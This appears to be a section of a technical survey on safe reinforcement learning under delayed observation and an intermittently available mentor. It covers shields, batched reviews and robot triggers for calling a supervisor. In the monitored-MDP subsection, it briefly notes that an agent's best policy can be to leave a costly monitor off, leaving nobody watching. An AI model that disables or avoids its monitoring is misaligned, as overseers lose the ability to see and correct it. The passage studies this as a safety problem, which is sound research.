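A shield is a filter that checks each action before the machine carries it out and replaces any that could lead to an accident. A shield that treats old information as current can approve an action that is no longer safe. Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation*, compute shields that allow for the worst possible delay:

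1. The designers model the situation as a game in which the environment and the agent take turns. The agent loses if the game ever reaches an unsafe state.
2. A program finds every action in every state after which the agent can still avoid losing, whatever the environment does. Without delay, this list is the shield.
3. The program repeats the calculation for a delay of one step, then two, and so on. A state from which the agent cannot guarantee safety at one delay is also unsafe at any longer delay, so the program removes it before continuing.
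4. While the machine runs, the shield looks up the last observed state together with the actions taken since. It approves the next action only if safety is still guaranteed in every state the machine might now be in.

In one test, a pedestrian can move 1 metre per half-second step. With a delay of three steps, the shield has a record of what the car has done since the last observation, but the pedestrian may be anywhere within 3 metres of their last observed position. The shield therefore makes the car brake earlier as the delay grows.

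If the agent's action is unsafe, the shield must choose a replacement. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis that covers the same method, describes two ways to rank the options. The controllability of a state is the longest delay at which it still counts as safe, and its robustness measures how far it is from an unsafe state. Since the current state is uncertain, the shield picks the action with the best average over the possible states. The two rankings usually led to the same choice.

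The shields prevented every collision in the driving simulator, although rounding errors in the model occasionally left the pedestrian shield with no approved action. In a grid world where a robot collected treasure while avoiding a child, a three-step delay reduced the number of treasures from 42.5 to 26.8 and raised the number of interventions from 91 to 122 in 2,000 steps.

Computing the pedestrian shield took 0.8 seconds without delay and 119 seconds with a three-step delay. Increasing the delay from two steps to three multiplied the time by 3.5. If each further step did the same, a shield for a ten-step delay, or five seconds of driving, would take about nine days to compute. (This is an original extrapolation.) The method also needs a model of everything the environment might do, which an agent that asks a mentor about unfamiliar states usually lacks.

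### Barrier filters

For machines that move continuously, engineers often use control barrier functions instead. A control barrier function gives a number that stays at or above zero as long as the machine is safe, for example its distance from an obstacle minus 10 metres. A filter changes each command as little as possible while keeping that number from falling below zero.

Alves Neto's survey *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (2026) notes that designers can adapt these filters to late information. The simplest way is to add a margin. If the distance reading is three seconds old and the gap can close by 2 metres per second, the true distance may be 6 metres shorter, so the filter has to treat a reading of 16 metres as 10. If the machine can work out how it has moved since the reading, the margin only has to cover what the obstacle might have done. (This example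 is the report's own.) Cano Córdoba and colleagues add that a filter designed for continuous time has to estimate what happens between sensor readings.

Alves Neto's survey compares five families of methods for learning under delay. Augmented states, networks with memory, prediction, and training on many different delays can improve performance but do not guarantee safety. Only methods with explicit safety constraints can guarantee it, and the survey recommends combining a policy that allows for delay with a safety filter.

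### A test with late actions

*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) tested four trained policies for a simulated car whose actions took effect zero, one, two or five steps late. There was one policy each from the standard algorithms PPO and TRPO, and one from each algorithm's "Lagrangian" version, which also penalizes unsafe behaviour. A policy that doesn't account for such a delay in effect treats old observations as current, because each action takes effect after the state it responds to has passed.

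GS and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes per setting. An episode failed if the car did not complete its task or accumulated more than 100 units of safety cost. The table shows the percentage of episodes that failed without added noise.

| Policy | No delay | 1 step | 2 steps | 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 19.5 | 18.2 | 15.8 | 12.4 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 13.7 | 17.6 | 15.2 | 16.3 |
| TRPO | 19.7 | 17.8 | 15.4 | 13.3 |
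| TRPO-Lagrangian | 4.6 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 4.2 |

Delay made only one policy worse. A policy passed if its failure rate was below 5% with high confidence. With action noise included, TRPO-Lagrangian failed all three settings without delay and passed seven of the nine with delay. GS and colleagues nevertheless call it unreliable under delay, which these figures do not support. Its improvement could be due to chance, but the larger ones for PPO and TRPO could not. TRPO-Lagrangian's average reward fell by a fifth at a delay of five steps, so the car may have met fewer hazards because it made less progress. (The statistical assessment and this explanation are original.)

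In Lee and colleagues' test, the pole fell within about 30 steps when the agent ignored a five-step delay, while the car was barely affected. A likely reason is that the car's situation changes less in five steps. The car's results still provide little evidence about catastrophe. With a one-step delay, the TRPO-Lagrangian policy passed even though it exceeded its safety budget in 2.5% of episodes, which would be far too many if each were a catastrophe.

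### How long advice stays usable

How much the state changes during the delay also determines how long a mentor's advice remains useful. (The calculations in this subsection are original.) An agent asks about an unfamiliar state and runs a safe fallback policy until the answer arrives Δ rounds later. If the state changes by at most v per round, it is now at most vΔ from the one the agent asked about. By local generalization, following the old answer lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round by at most

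LvΔ.

The old answer is certain to pass the distance test of Plaut and colleagues only while vΔ is at most ε. With ε = 0.01 and v = 0.001, Δ can be at most 10 rounds. If one unit of distance is a kilometre and a round lasts a tenth of a second, the vehicle is travelling at 10 metres per second and advice stays usable for one second.

The agent should not simply copy an answer that passes this test, because each late answer can add up to Lε of risk, whereas a prompt answer adds none. Over the 10,000 safety queries of the earlier example, with L = 1, the bound on total added risk would be 100, which is vacuous.

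A better rule is to store the answer with the state the agent asked about, and let the default learner propose an action for the current state. The agent takes the proposal only if it passes the usual distance test, and otherwise continues with the fallback and asks again. Only wrong proposals then add risk. The earlier example has at most 10 wrong proposals on average, so the bound on total added risk returns to 0.1, as long as the fallback is safe and training answers arrive on time. If vΔ is larger than ε, the agent may keep using the fallback indefinitely, because each answer can be out of date by the time it arrives.

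v has to be large enough to account for the fastest possible change. If a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van, the state changes almost at once, and advice from a second earlier that the road was clear is worthless. An agent that sees its current state can notice the change and discard the advice.

If the agent's observations are delayed too, this rule no longer protects it. A proposal that is right for the state the agent sees may be wrong for the state it is in, and this could happen in every round. The agent could instead ask the mentor what to do given an old observation and the actions taken since, which together form an augmented state. The guarantee would then compare the agent with a mentor who has the same delayed information, provided local generalization holds for augmented states.

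The larger state space makes that guarantee much weaker. With a two-dimensional state and five past actions, each described by one number, the augmented state has seven dimensions. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, the journal paper's formulas give a catastrophe regret of 0.42 and about 422,000 questions, compared with 0.1 and 100,000 for the two-dimensional state alone.

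## Periodic review and stretches without a mentor

A mentor may read a machine's records only once a week, or be away for a day without warning. The agent then gets no answers for a long stretch, followed by many at once.

### Batched bandits

Doctors run clinical trials in this way. They treat a group of patients, wait for the results and then plan the next phase. Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues (2015), in *Batched bandit problems*, study a learner that chooses between two actions for T rounds and sees its results only at the end of each of M batches. The last batch ends with the run, so M batches allow M − 1 useful reviews. Their policy works as follows:

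1. In every batch except the last, the learner takes both actions equally often.
2. At each review, it tests whether one action is clearly better. If so, it takes that action for the rest of the run.
3. If no test has settled the matter by the start of the last batch, it picks the action with the higher average so far.

With well-chosen review times, worst-case regret is of order T^(1/(2 − 2^(1−M))), up to logarithmic factors, and no policy with M batches achieves a better rate.

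After *t* rounds, the learner can't reliably detect a difference between the actions smaller than about 1/√*t*. If it reviews its results after *t* rounds and next after *u* rounds, an undetected difference can add about *u*/√*t* to its regret. The first batch can add up to its own length. The best schedule makes all these losses equal. If each loss is *a*, the first review comes after *a* rounds, and each later batch ends after *a*√*t* rounds in total, where *t* is the previous review time. The table gives the results for a million rounds, without constants and logarithms.

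| Batches | Reviews after round | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 2,700 and 139,000 | 2,700 |
| 4 | 1,600, 63,000 and 398,000 | 1,600 |
| 5 | 1,250, 44,000, 263,000 and 640,000 | 1,250 |
| No limit | Every round | 1,000 |

Equal batches do much worse. With five, the first review comes after 200,000 rounds, and by then the learner has taken the worse action 100,000 times. Intervals that grow by a constant factor work well if the actions differ a lot, but with five batches their worst-case regret is about 4,000.

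Perchet and colleagues compared these schedules in simulation with UCB2, a standard algorithm that updates more often. With normally distributed rewards and 10,000 to 40,000 rounds, five batches with the best review times gave lower regret than UCB2, which used about 50 batches. They also estimate that a medical study whose outcomes take six months to observe would last a year and a half with their batches, but up to 28 years with UCB2.

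Gao, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem*, extend the result to any number of actions. They also let the learner choose each review time after seeing the results so far, and prove that this improves the rate by logarithmic factors at most. In their test with three actions and 50,000 rounds, a learner with four batches did nearly as well as one with no batch limit. *Batched Kernelized Bandits* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about flexible review times for problems in which similar actions have similar rewards.

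A learner needs more reviews if it can't store everything it has seen. *Few Batches or Little Memory, But Not Both* (2026) proves that with N actions and W bits of memory, near-optimal regret takes at least on the order of N/W batches. Frequent updates are unnecessary even when the best action depends on the situation. The algorithm in *Vanilla Policy Optimization Is Both Optimal and Differentially Private* (2026) keeps the best regret rate while doubling the wait after each update, so it updates about 20 times in a million rounds.

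### Learning with few policy changes

Reinforcement learning needs more reviews, because the agent has to learn how to reach a state before it can explore beyond it. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Near-Optimal Regret Bounds for Multi-batch Reinforcement Learning*, consider K episodes of H steps, with S states and A actions. The agent fixes its review times in advance. Their algorithm has regret of order √(SAH³K), the best rate for large K, with about H + log₂ log₂ K batches. For a million episodes of ten steps, that is about 14. They also prove that at least H/log_A K + log₂ log₂ K batches are necessary, or about five with four actions. (Both figures omit constants.)

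Within a batch, this agent can draw a different policy for each episode from a fixed mixture. An agent that deploys one deterministic policy at a time has to change it far more often. In *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with loglog(T) Switching Cost*, Qiao, Yin and colleagues (2022) show that such an agent needs on the order of HSA changes to achieve any sublinear regret, where H is the number of steps per episode, S the number of states and A the number of actions. With 100 states, four actions and ten steps, HSA is 4,000. They show that regret of order √T over T steps requires on the order of HSA log log T changes. They also distinguish changing the policy rarely from reviewing results rarely, since some algorithms change their policy rarely but monitor every result to decide when, and such algorithms would not work with a mentor who is away.

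*Variance-Aware Fine-Grained Gap-Dependent Bounds for Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a tighter bound on policy changes when every state has a single best action at each step. In that bound, the coefficient of log K is proportional to H²S and doesn't depend on the number of actions.

Some researchers count deployments because engineers have to check each new policy before using it. Matsushima, Furuta and colleagues (2020) introduced the term "deployment efficiency" for this measure in *Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Model-Based Offline Optimization*. After each deployment, their algorithm, BREMEN, trains several models of the environment on all the data so far. It then improves the policy inside these models through small updates, starting from an imitation of the last deployed policy. BREMEN learned to move four simulated robots with 5 to 10 deployments of 100,000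 or 200,000 steps each. SAC, a standard algorithm, needed fewer steps in total but 100,000 to 500,000 deployments, and it often made little progress when limited to as many deployments as BREMEN.

*Towards Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) proves that the number of deployments can't be reduced to a constant. If d features describe each state and action, finding a near-optimal policy in episodes of H steps takes on the order of dH deployments with deterministic policies, and about H with mixtures of policies. In the paper's example of a treatment given in stages, patients drop out if an early stage doesn't work, and the doctors collect too little data to plan the later stages.

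Fewer deployments mean fewer policies to check, but each policy runs longer before anyone sees the results. BREMEN's first policy is random, so a physical robot would move at random for at least 100,000 steps before the first review.

### Why a few reviews do not prevent catastrophe

In the two-batch schedule above, the learner takes each action 5,000 times before it sees any result. If one of the actions carries a 0.1% risk of catastrophe each time, the learner survives the first batch with probability 0.7%. With five batches the first is shorter, and the probability rises to 54%. Reading every result at once would not solve the problem, because the result that reveals the danger is the catastrophe itself. (The calculations in this subsection are original.)

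The agent needs safety answers before it acts, so between reviews it may act only in situations that earlier answers already cover. In other situations, it needs a waiting action or a fallback policy.

If waiting leaves the state unchanged, the agent stays in the first unfamiliar state it reaches until the mentor comes, so it gets only one safety answer per review. The earlier example, with 10,000 safety queries in a million rounds, would need 10,000 reviews, and the agent would also lose reward while it waited.

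A fallback policy that keeps the machine working lets the agent collect many questions for each review. Suppose the state space has 10,000 cells, each round's state falls in a random cell, and one answer is right for a whole cell. The agent runs the fallback in every cell without an answer, and at each review the mentor answers all the questions collected since the previous review. If the last review came after round t, the agent needs the fallback in the current round with probability about e^(−t/10,000), the chance that it had not visited the current cell by then. Adding up these probabilities over a million rounds gives the third column of the table.

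| Review schedule | Reviews | Fallback rounds | Extra fallback rounds after a badly timed move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 10,000 rounds | 99 | 15,800 | 15,800 |
| After 1, 2, 4, 8, … rounds | 20 | 14,400 | 476,000 |
| Four-batch schedule of Perchet and colleagues | 3 | 54,700 | 602,000 |
| After every 1,000 fallback rounds | 13 | 13,000 | 13,000 |

Even if the mentor reviewed the agent's work after every round, there would still be about 10,000 fallback rounds, one for each cell. Steadily lengthening the time between reviews keeps the number close to that with only 20 reviews, provided that the agent's surroundings stay the same.

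The last column assumes that the agent moves permanently to 10,000 new cells at the worst possible time. With lengthening intervals, that time is just after the last review, and the agent then uses its fallback until the end of the run. A fixed interval limits the harm but uses many reviews in which the agent has almost nothing to ask. Reviews triggered by unfamiliar states avoid both problems, but only if the mentor comes when called. Flexible review times hardly help in the setting of Gao and colleagues because that setting never changes.

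If the mentor's action can vary within a cell, the agent also depends on training answers. With a review every 10,000 rounds, these answers arrive up to 10,000 rounds late, which raises the earlier bound on total added risk from 0.1 to 100. Even a delay of ten rounds doubles that bound.

### Random absence, long outages and bad timing

Now suppose that the mentor is present in each round with probability q, independently of everything else. This is a common simplification for missing human labels in imitation learning. The agent still asks training queries with probability k/T, so training answers arrive at a rate of qk/T per round. The bound on expected mistakes rises from (T/k)d to (T/(qk))d. If questions to an absent mentor don't count towards the budget, the agent can make up for this by asking with probability k/(qT), as long as that is at most 1. (The calculations in this subsection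 are original, except where they come directly from a named theorem.)

A safety query takes 1/q rounds on average, including the round in which the mentor answers. If q is 0.1, the agent waits nine rounds on average and acts in the tenth. As with other random delays, the agent must be able to wait safely for much longer than the average. If it can't wait at all, a single absence of the mentor may be decisive, as in Heaven or Hell.

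The effect of a mentor's absence also depends on how the rounds without the mentor are spread over the run. *Adversarially Batched Online Learning* (Qiao and Wu, 2026) studies a learner that can update only at times an adversary chooses. If the adversary also chooses the losses, the best achievable regret is of order √(b₁² + b₂² + …), where b₁, b₂, … are the lengths of the gaps between updates. This omits factors that depend on the number of actions.

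The next table applies this formula to a mentor who is absent for 10,000 of a million rounds. It assumes 10,000 safety queries spread evenly over the run. The second column is for an agent that cannot wait, and the third is for one that can wait without changing its state.

| When the mentor is absent | Safety queries not answered in time | Rounds spent waiting | Regret from learning |
|---|---|---|---|
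| Never | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| In random rounds | 100 | 100 | 1,010 |
| In one outage at a random time | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |
| In exactly the rounds when the agent asks a safety query | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,010 |

One long outage is the worst pattern for learning, because squaring the gaps gives long ones more weight, but the greatest risk to safety is a series of brief absences that coincide with the safety queries. These absences add almost nothing to regret from learning, but if the agent can't wait, they leave it without help in every unfamiliar state. Such timing can arise without an adversary, as when a storm makes roads unfamiliar to a vehicle and cuts its radio link at the same time.

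The timing of a long outage matters too. Qiao and Wu show that in stochastic problems the regret bound for N actions is √(αNT) up to logarithmic factors, where α is the largest ratio of any gap to the number of rounds before it. An outage of 10,000 rounds multiplies the bound by ten if it starts after 100 rounds, but leaves it unchanged if it starts after 10,000 or more. In the example with cells, an outage of the same length causes about 10,000 fallback rounds if it comes at the start of the run, but only 67 if it comes after 50,000 rounds. The agent loses this advantage if it moves to new cells. If the outage is planned, as some losses of contact with spacecraft are, the agent can stay in familiar states until it ends.

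An unplanned outage also makes it hard to set the learning rate, because the best rate depends on gaps that haven't happened yet. The standard remedy is to guess the sum of the squared gaps and use hard restarts, much as Prudent-Banker does with the total delay. One long outage can push the sum past the guess by any amount, and Qiao and Wu construct cases in which a simple version of this method has regret proportional to T, although T^(3/4) is achievable. Their own version sets each new guess to twice the sum just observed and achieves the same regret rate as a learner that knows all the gaps in advance.

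### When the agent affects whether the mentor is there

So far, the mentor's absence has not depended on what the agent does. But a robot can drive out of radio range, or into a room without a camera. In 2024, Parisi and colleagues introduced the monitored Markov decision process to model such cases. It adds a second process, the monitor, which determines whether the agent sees its reward. The agent observes the states of both the environment and the monitor and can affect both. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives the example of a human supervisor who leaves. The agent no longer sees any rewards, but its task has not changed, because the supervisor would still give the same rewards if present.

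The agent can learn to predict rewards from the rounds in which it saw them, and use the predictions when the monitor is off. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) credits this method to Parisi and colleagues. The method can't work if the agent can never see the rewards, a case the paper calls "hopeless".

Standard exploration can fail in these problems. In an example from *Beyond Optimism* (2024), an agent can collect a small coin nearby or a large one further away, with a small penalty for each step. It sees a coin's value only if it has first pressed a button that turns on monitoring, which also carries a penalty. Many algorithms explore by assuming that anything untried is as good as possible. An agent using such an algorithm expects both coins to be worth the same, so it takes the nearer one without pressing the button and never learns that the other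 is worth more.

A monitor that charges for its attention can create a safety problem even when the agent explores well. Once the agent has learned the rewards, its best policy is to leave the monitor off, so nobody is watching if its surroundings later change. The monitor also shows rewards only after the action, so it cannot replace answers to safety queries. But the idea of a monitor with its own state could help an agent that has a mentor. Such an agent could learn where it can reach the mentor, and go back there before entering unfamiliar territory. (These are original observations.)

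Research on action advice treats the mentor's availability as a budget. Da Silva and colleagues proposed in 2020 that the student should ask when it is uncertain. *Methodical Advice Collection and Reuse in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) develops this approach by using a second neural network to measure the student's uncertainty about each state. The student uses advice from the start. Once it has enough uncertainty measurements, it uses them to set a threshold and asks only when its uncertainty is above that threshold.

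A threshold based on recent uncertainty can fail just when the agent needs help most. In a new region where every state is unfamiliar, all the recent measurements are high, so the threshold may rise until the student asks about only some of those states. The fixed familiarity radius of Plaut and colleagues does not adjust in this way, so their agent would ask in all of them until its answers covered the region. (This comparison is original.)

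## When a robot should call its supervisor

Most robots that ask for help learn by imitation, training on records of what a person did in each situation. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, classifies ways of adding human help by who starts the exchange. The learning algorithm can request the right action for a recorded state, the robot can ask for help, or the human can take control. A scheme is robot-gated if the robot decides when the human takes over, and human-gated if the human decides.

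### Training on corrections

A robot that only copies demonstrations gets into trouble after its first mistake, because the mistake takes it to states that no demonstration covers. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain that a policy with an error rate of ε in the expert's states can make up to T²ε mistakes in T steps. Their algorithm, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), collects examples from the robot's own states instead:

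1. The robot trains a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. It runs this policy and records the states it reaches.
3. The expert gives the right action for each recorded state.
4. The robot adds these answers to its data, retrains on everything, and returns to step 2.

The extra cost relative to the expert is then at most uTε plus a constant. Here ε is the error rate of the best available policy in the states the robot visited, and u is the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert acts from then on. For 1,000 steps and an error rate of 0.05%, the earlier bound is 500, and DAgger's is 0.5 plus the constant if u is 1. But a trap can make u as large as T, which brings the bound back to 500. DAgger's advantage therefore depends on mistakes being repairable. (The example and the comparison with traps are original.)

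DAgger needs the expert's answers only when it retrains, so the expert could give them days later. Until then, the robot acts on its own policy with no protection. In an optional version, the expert's action sometimes replaces the robot's during a run, so the expert must answer promptly.

### Predicted disagreement and doubt

Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, point out that people drive badly when their commands have no effect on the car, as happens when they label DAgger's states while the robot drives. Their SafeDAgger gives the human real control, but only when the robot seems likely to go wrong. A second network predicts whether the robot's action π_R(s) will differ too much from the human's action π_H(s). The robot calls if it predicts that

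‖π_R(s) − π_H(s)‖² > τ.

In the SafeDAgger experiments, τ was 0.0025, which corresponds to a difference of 0.05 on a steering scale from −1 to 1. In a racing simulator, a policy trained only on demonstrations drove perfectly when this trigger could hand control to the expert, who drove for 7% of the time on empty roads and 11% in traffic. After three rounds of SafeDAgger training, the policy drove perfectly by itself.

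The expert was a program that took over in the same step, which lasted a thirtieth of a second. Zhang and Cho also trained the second network to predict disagreement one second ahead and reported a similar trend. A human supervisor would then have one second to respond, during which a car at 50 miles per hour travels about 22 metres.

A fixed limit on disagreement can be too strict on an open road and too loose beside a wall. Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, add a measure of doubt. They train several networks on the same task and calculate the variance σ² of their proposed actions. The robot acts only if its average proposal ā_R is close to the human's action a_H and the networks agree:

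‖ā_R − a_H‖² ≤ τ and σ² ≤ χ.

In their simulations, doubt alone was a better trigger than disagreement alone at the same level of safety, and combining the two was better still. Doubt serves the same purpose as the distance test of Plaut and colleagues, but it provides no guarantee, because all the networks can output the same wrong action in an unfamiliar state.

EnsembleDAgger needs the human to supply an action at every step. If the robot's doubt is high, the human acts, and if it is low, the robot compares its action with the human's. *CubeDAgger* (2025) points out that this constant input eases the problem of slow human decisions. But it also leaves the supervisor no time for other work.

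### Separate thresholds for calling and handing back

SafeDAgger can return control after one step and call again soon afterwards. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, measure the resulting burden on the supervisor as

L × (number of switches) + (number of human actions),

where L is the time one switch takes, in units of one action. Each call involves two switches. Ten calls of two actions each take 20L + 20 units of the supervisor's time, whereas two calls of ten actions take only 4L + 20.

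LazyDAgger calls the supervisor when it predicts that the robot's and supervisor's actions will differ by more than a threshold, β_H. It returns control to the robot only when the measured difference falls below a lower threshold, β_R. The gap between the thresholds reduces switching back and forth, as it does in a thermostat. During training, the algorithm also adds noise to the supervisor's actions so that the robot sees more varied states.

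Hoque and colleagues tested the triggers on a two-armed robot that smoothed, aligned and folded a cloth, with ten trials per method. LazyDAgger succeeded eight times and SafeDAgger twice, while a robot without help never succeeded. LazyDAgger needed 21 switches and 43 human actions, compared with 53 switches and 34 human actions for SafeDAgger, so its total burden is lower if a switch adds more than 0.28 times the burden of a human action. In both of LazyDAgger's failures, the robot did not call the supervisor even though its actions differed greatly from the supervisor's.

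The quantity L measures the supervisor's lost time, not the danger to the robot. LazyDAgger assumes the task can pause while control switches between the robot and the supervisor. That is reasonable when the task is handling a cloth on a table, because the cloth stays where it is.

### Novelty, risk and a target call rate

A robot can also fail in a familiar state if the task there requires precision. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, therefore have the robot call if

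Novelty(s) > δ_H or Risk(s, a) > β_H.

Novelty is the variance within an ensemble, as in EnsembleDAgger. Risk is 1 − Q(s, a), where Q estimates the discounted probability that the robot will reach its goal by itself after taking action a in state s. The robot regains control when both its risk and its disagreement with the human are low.

The supervisor chooses a target call rate, such as 1% of steps, and the algorithm sets each threshold at the level that 1% of the robot's past states exceeded. Because the novelty and risk tests have separate thresholds, the total call rate can exceed the target. In the first experiment, novelty triggered calls in 1.15% of steps and risk in 0.79%, so the combined rate was almost 2%.

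In that experiment, a simulated robot arm had to pick up a ring and thread it over a peg. The table includes HG-DAgger, a human-gated method in which the supervisor watches continuously.

| Method | Successes alone, out of 100 | Successes with help, out of 20 | Human actions per successful training episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 24 | – | – |
| SafeDAgger | 24 | 17 | 19.8 |
| LazyDAgger | 48 | 11 | 13.2 |
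| HG-DAgger | 57 | 20 | 20.3 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 73 | 20 | 43.6 |

ThriftyDAgger did best, but it also received more than twice as many corrections as any other method, so its lead may come partly from having more data. On a physical surgical robot that routed a cable around four pegs, it succeeded in 12 of 15 trials without help, compared with 10 for HG-DAgger and none for a policy trained only on demonstrations. With help, both interactive methods succeeded in all 15.

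These perfect scores say little about rare accidents. Twenty successes in 20 trials are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 14%, and 15 out of 15 with a rate of up to 18%. They also depend on prompt help. A successful episode with help took about 106 of the 175 steps allowed and included 1.35 calls on average. If the clock kept running, an average wait of about 51 steps per call would use up the remaining time. (These are original calculations.)

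Hoque and colleagues also ran a user study in which ten people each supervised three simulated robots for 350 steps. With the robot-gated methods, participants played a memory game whenever no robot needed help.

| Method | Tasks completed | Calls | Pairs found in the game | Idle steps per robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 3.0 | 22.1 | 17.7 | 38.4 |
| LazyDAgger | 5.1 | 10.0 | 20.9 | 37.1 |
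| ThriftyDAgger | 9.2 | 7.9 | 33.0 | 25.8 |

We estimated the delay by multiplying the idle steps by the number of robots, three, and dividing by the number of calls. The average wait per call was about 10 steps for ThriftyDAgger, 11 for LazyDAgger and 5 for SafeDAgger. SafeDAgger's robots waited less per call because its calls were short, but it made so many calls that its total wait was the longest. The robots waited safely because the simulation let them stand still.

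### A supervisor who changes and answers only sometimes

The triggers so far do not adjust their uncertainty estimates during a run. Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, use each correction to adjust the robot's uncertainty immediately. Their method, ConformalDAgger, puts an interval around the robot's proposed action and tries to keep the human's action inside it at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time. A miss is a step in which the human's action falls outside. After each step, the interval's half-width q changes to

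q + (γ/p)(miss − α) if the human's action is visible, and stays the same otherwise.

Here "miss" is 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit, α is the target miss rate, γ is the step size and p is the probability of seeing the human's action in that step. With α = 0.1, γ = 0.01 and p = 0.1, a miss widens the interval by 0.09 and a hit narrows it by 0.01. These changes cancel out when one answer in ten is a miss. Dividing by p is importance weighting, as in label-efficient prediction. The method adjusts the two sides of the interval separately, and the robot calls when the whole interval becomes too wide.

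Zhao and colleagues prove a bound on how far the average miss rate over T steps can be from α. For a constant step size and answer probability, it simplifies to

B/(γT) + 1/(pT),

where B is the largest possible error. With B = 1 and the settings above, the bound is 0.011 for 10,000 steps, so the miss rate lies between 8.9% and 11.1%. For 100 steps, the bound is above 1 and guarantees nothing. (These are original calculations.) Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee concerns the long run, while robots usually run for a limited time.

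They state the bound for every run, but their proof averages over the random arrival of answers. In a run where no answers happen to arrive, the interval never changes and the robot can miss in every step. The guarantee is therefore about the expected miss rate. In a single run with these settings, the actual rate typically differs by roughly a further 0.9/√T, or 0.009 over 10,000 steps. (This is an original observation and estimate.)

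In simulation, a robot learned to move a cup to the expert's preferred place, and then the expert chose a different place. ConformalDAgger immediately raised the share of steps with human help from about 20% to 60%, while EnsembleDAgger stayed near 30%. ConformalDAgger's miss rate peaked at 40% and settled at 20%, while EnsembleDAgger's peaked at 100% and settled at 40%. The two methods performed similarly when the expert's preference stayed the same, even if the robot's starting position changed.

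Zhao and colleagues also taught a physical robot arm to wipe a line off a whiteboard with straight strokes. When the expert switched to a zigzag, ConformalDAgger queried the expert more than SafeDAgger or EnsembleDAgger did, and produced a clearer zigzag after retraining.

The width of the interval depends only on past answers, not on the current state. ConformalDAgger can therefore detect that its recent actions were wrong, but not that the next situation is unfamiliar. This makes it a poor source of safety queries. (This observation and those in the next paragraph are original.)

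The method allows for a supervisor who rarely volunteers corrections, but assumes the supervisor always answers the robot's calls. If calls go unanswered, the interval stays wide and the robot keeps calling. The calculation also omits the steps with unanswered calls, so the method no longer controls the miss rate when the robot most needs help.

### Calls that come after the mistake

A trigger for calling the supervisor can be accurate but fire too late to prevent a mistake. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) studied agents in CoinRun, a platform game. During standard training, the coin is always at the far end of the level, so agents learn to run there and ignore a coin placed elsewhere. Asking for help consistently improved their performance, but triggers based on the agent's internal state called for help only after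 the agent had made a mistake. Further tests suggested that the agent's network did not represent the coin at all, so a misplaced coin would not raise its uncertainty.

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh et al., 2025) presents YRC-Bench, a benchmark for deciding when to hand over control in several kinds of environment. The agent has no contact with experts during training, so it cannot learn from past calls which ones were useful. The experts are simulated, which makes triggers easy to compare but leaves out human response times.

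Some agents are designed to call late. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) considers agents that get stuck, such as a robot arm that has pushed an object off the table. Its method, PAINT, trains a classifier to recognize states from which the agent cannot recover by itself. The agent asks a human to reset the environment when the classifier estimates a less than 50% chance that the state is recoverable.

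The human also labels some of the states since the last reset. Every state after the first unrecoverable one is also unrecoverable, so a binary search can find the first one. In a record of 100,000 steps, the search takes about 17 labels. The agent then learns to give low value to actions that lead to such states. On two object-handling tasks, PAINT needed 80 and 124 resets, or about one every 25,000 steps. This was up to 15 times fewer than earlier methods needed.

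The agent can take random actions while it waits for help. In a maze with trenches, this improved learning because the agent saw more of the states it had to avoid. PAINT can therefore work with a slow supervisor, but only because a reset repairs everything. Random movement would be dangerous near people, and a state that no human can reset is catastrophic even if the agent reports it immediately.

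### Triggers for large robot policies

Many recent robots use vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. A trigger that depends on the inside of a particular network needs new calibration whenever the network changes. Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık (2026), in *Reward-DAgger*, avoid this by watching the task instead. A separate pretrained model estimates from the camera images how much of the task is complete, on a scale from 0 to 1. The robot calls in either of two cases:

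- Over a short window, progress shows a clear downward trend and has fallen by at least a set amount, for example because the robot dropped an object.
- Over a longer window, progress shows no clear upward trend, for example because the robot keeps missing its grasp.

The trend is the rank correlation between progress and time, which is 1 if progress always rises and −1 if it always falls. On each of four simulated tasks, the best setting had a balanced accuracy of at least 96%, higher than any of the five other triggers tested, including ThriftyDAgger's. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failed runs in which the robot calls and the share of successful runs in which it does not. Li and colleagues then used one setting, chosen in simulation, on a physical arm controlled by π0.5, a large vision-language-action model. The setting worked on four new tasks without adjustment.

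Even an accurate trigger can waste much of a supervisor's attention when failures are rare. Suppose both shares are 96% and one run in 100 fails. In 1,000 runs, the robot makes about 10 justified calls and 40 false ones. (This is an original calculation.)

Li and colleagues also measured how early the trigger fires, counting from the start of each failed run because the moment of failure is hard to identify. This doesn't include the time the human takes to answer. Also, by the time progress declines, something has already gone wrong. A supervisor can pick up a dropped block at any time, but to save a glass, the robot would have to call before dropping it.

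*INSIGHT* (2025) instead uses the uncertainty of the robot's own vision-language-action model, which produces actions as a sequence of tokens, each with a probability. A second network tracks the uncertainty of these tokens over time and uses it to determine when the robot should ask for help. Detailed training labels gave the most reliable results, and coarser ones were a practical alternative. Conformal prediction, the approach behind ConformalDAgger, was useful only as a baseline.

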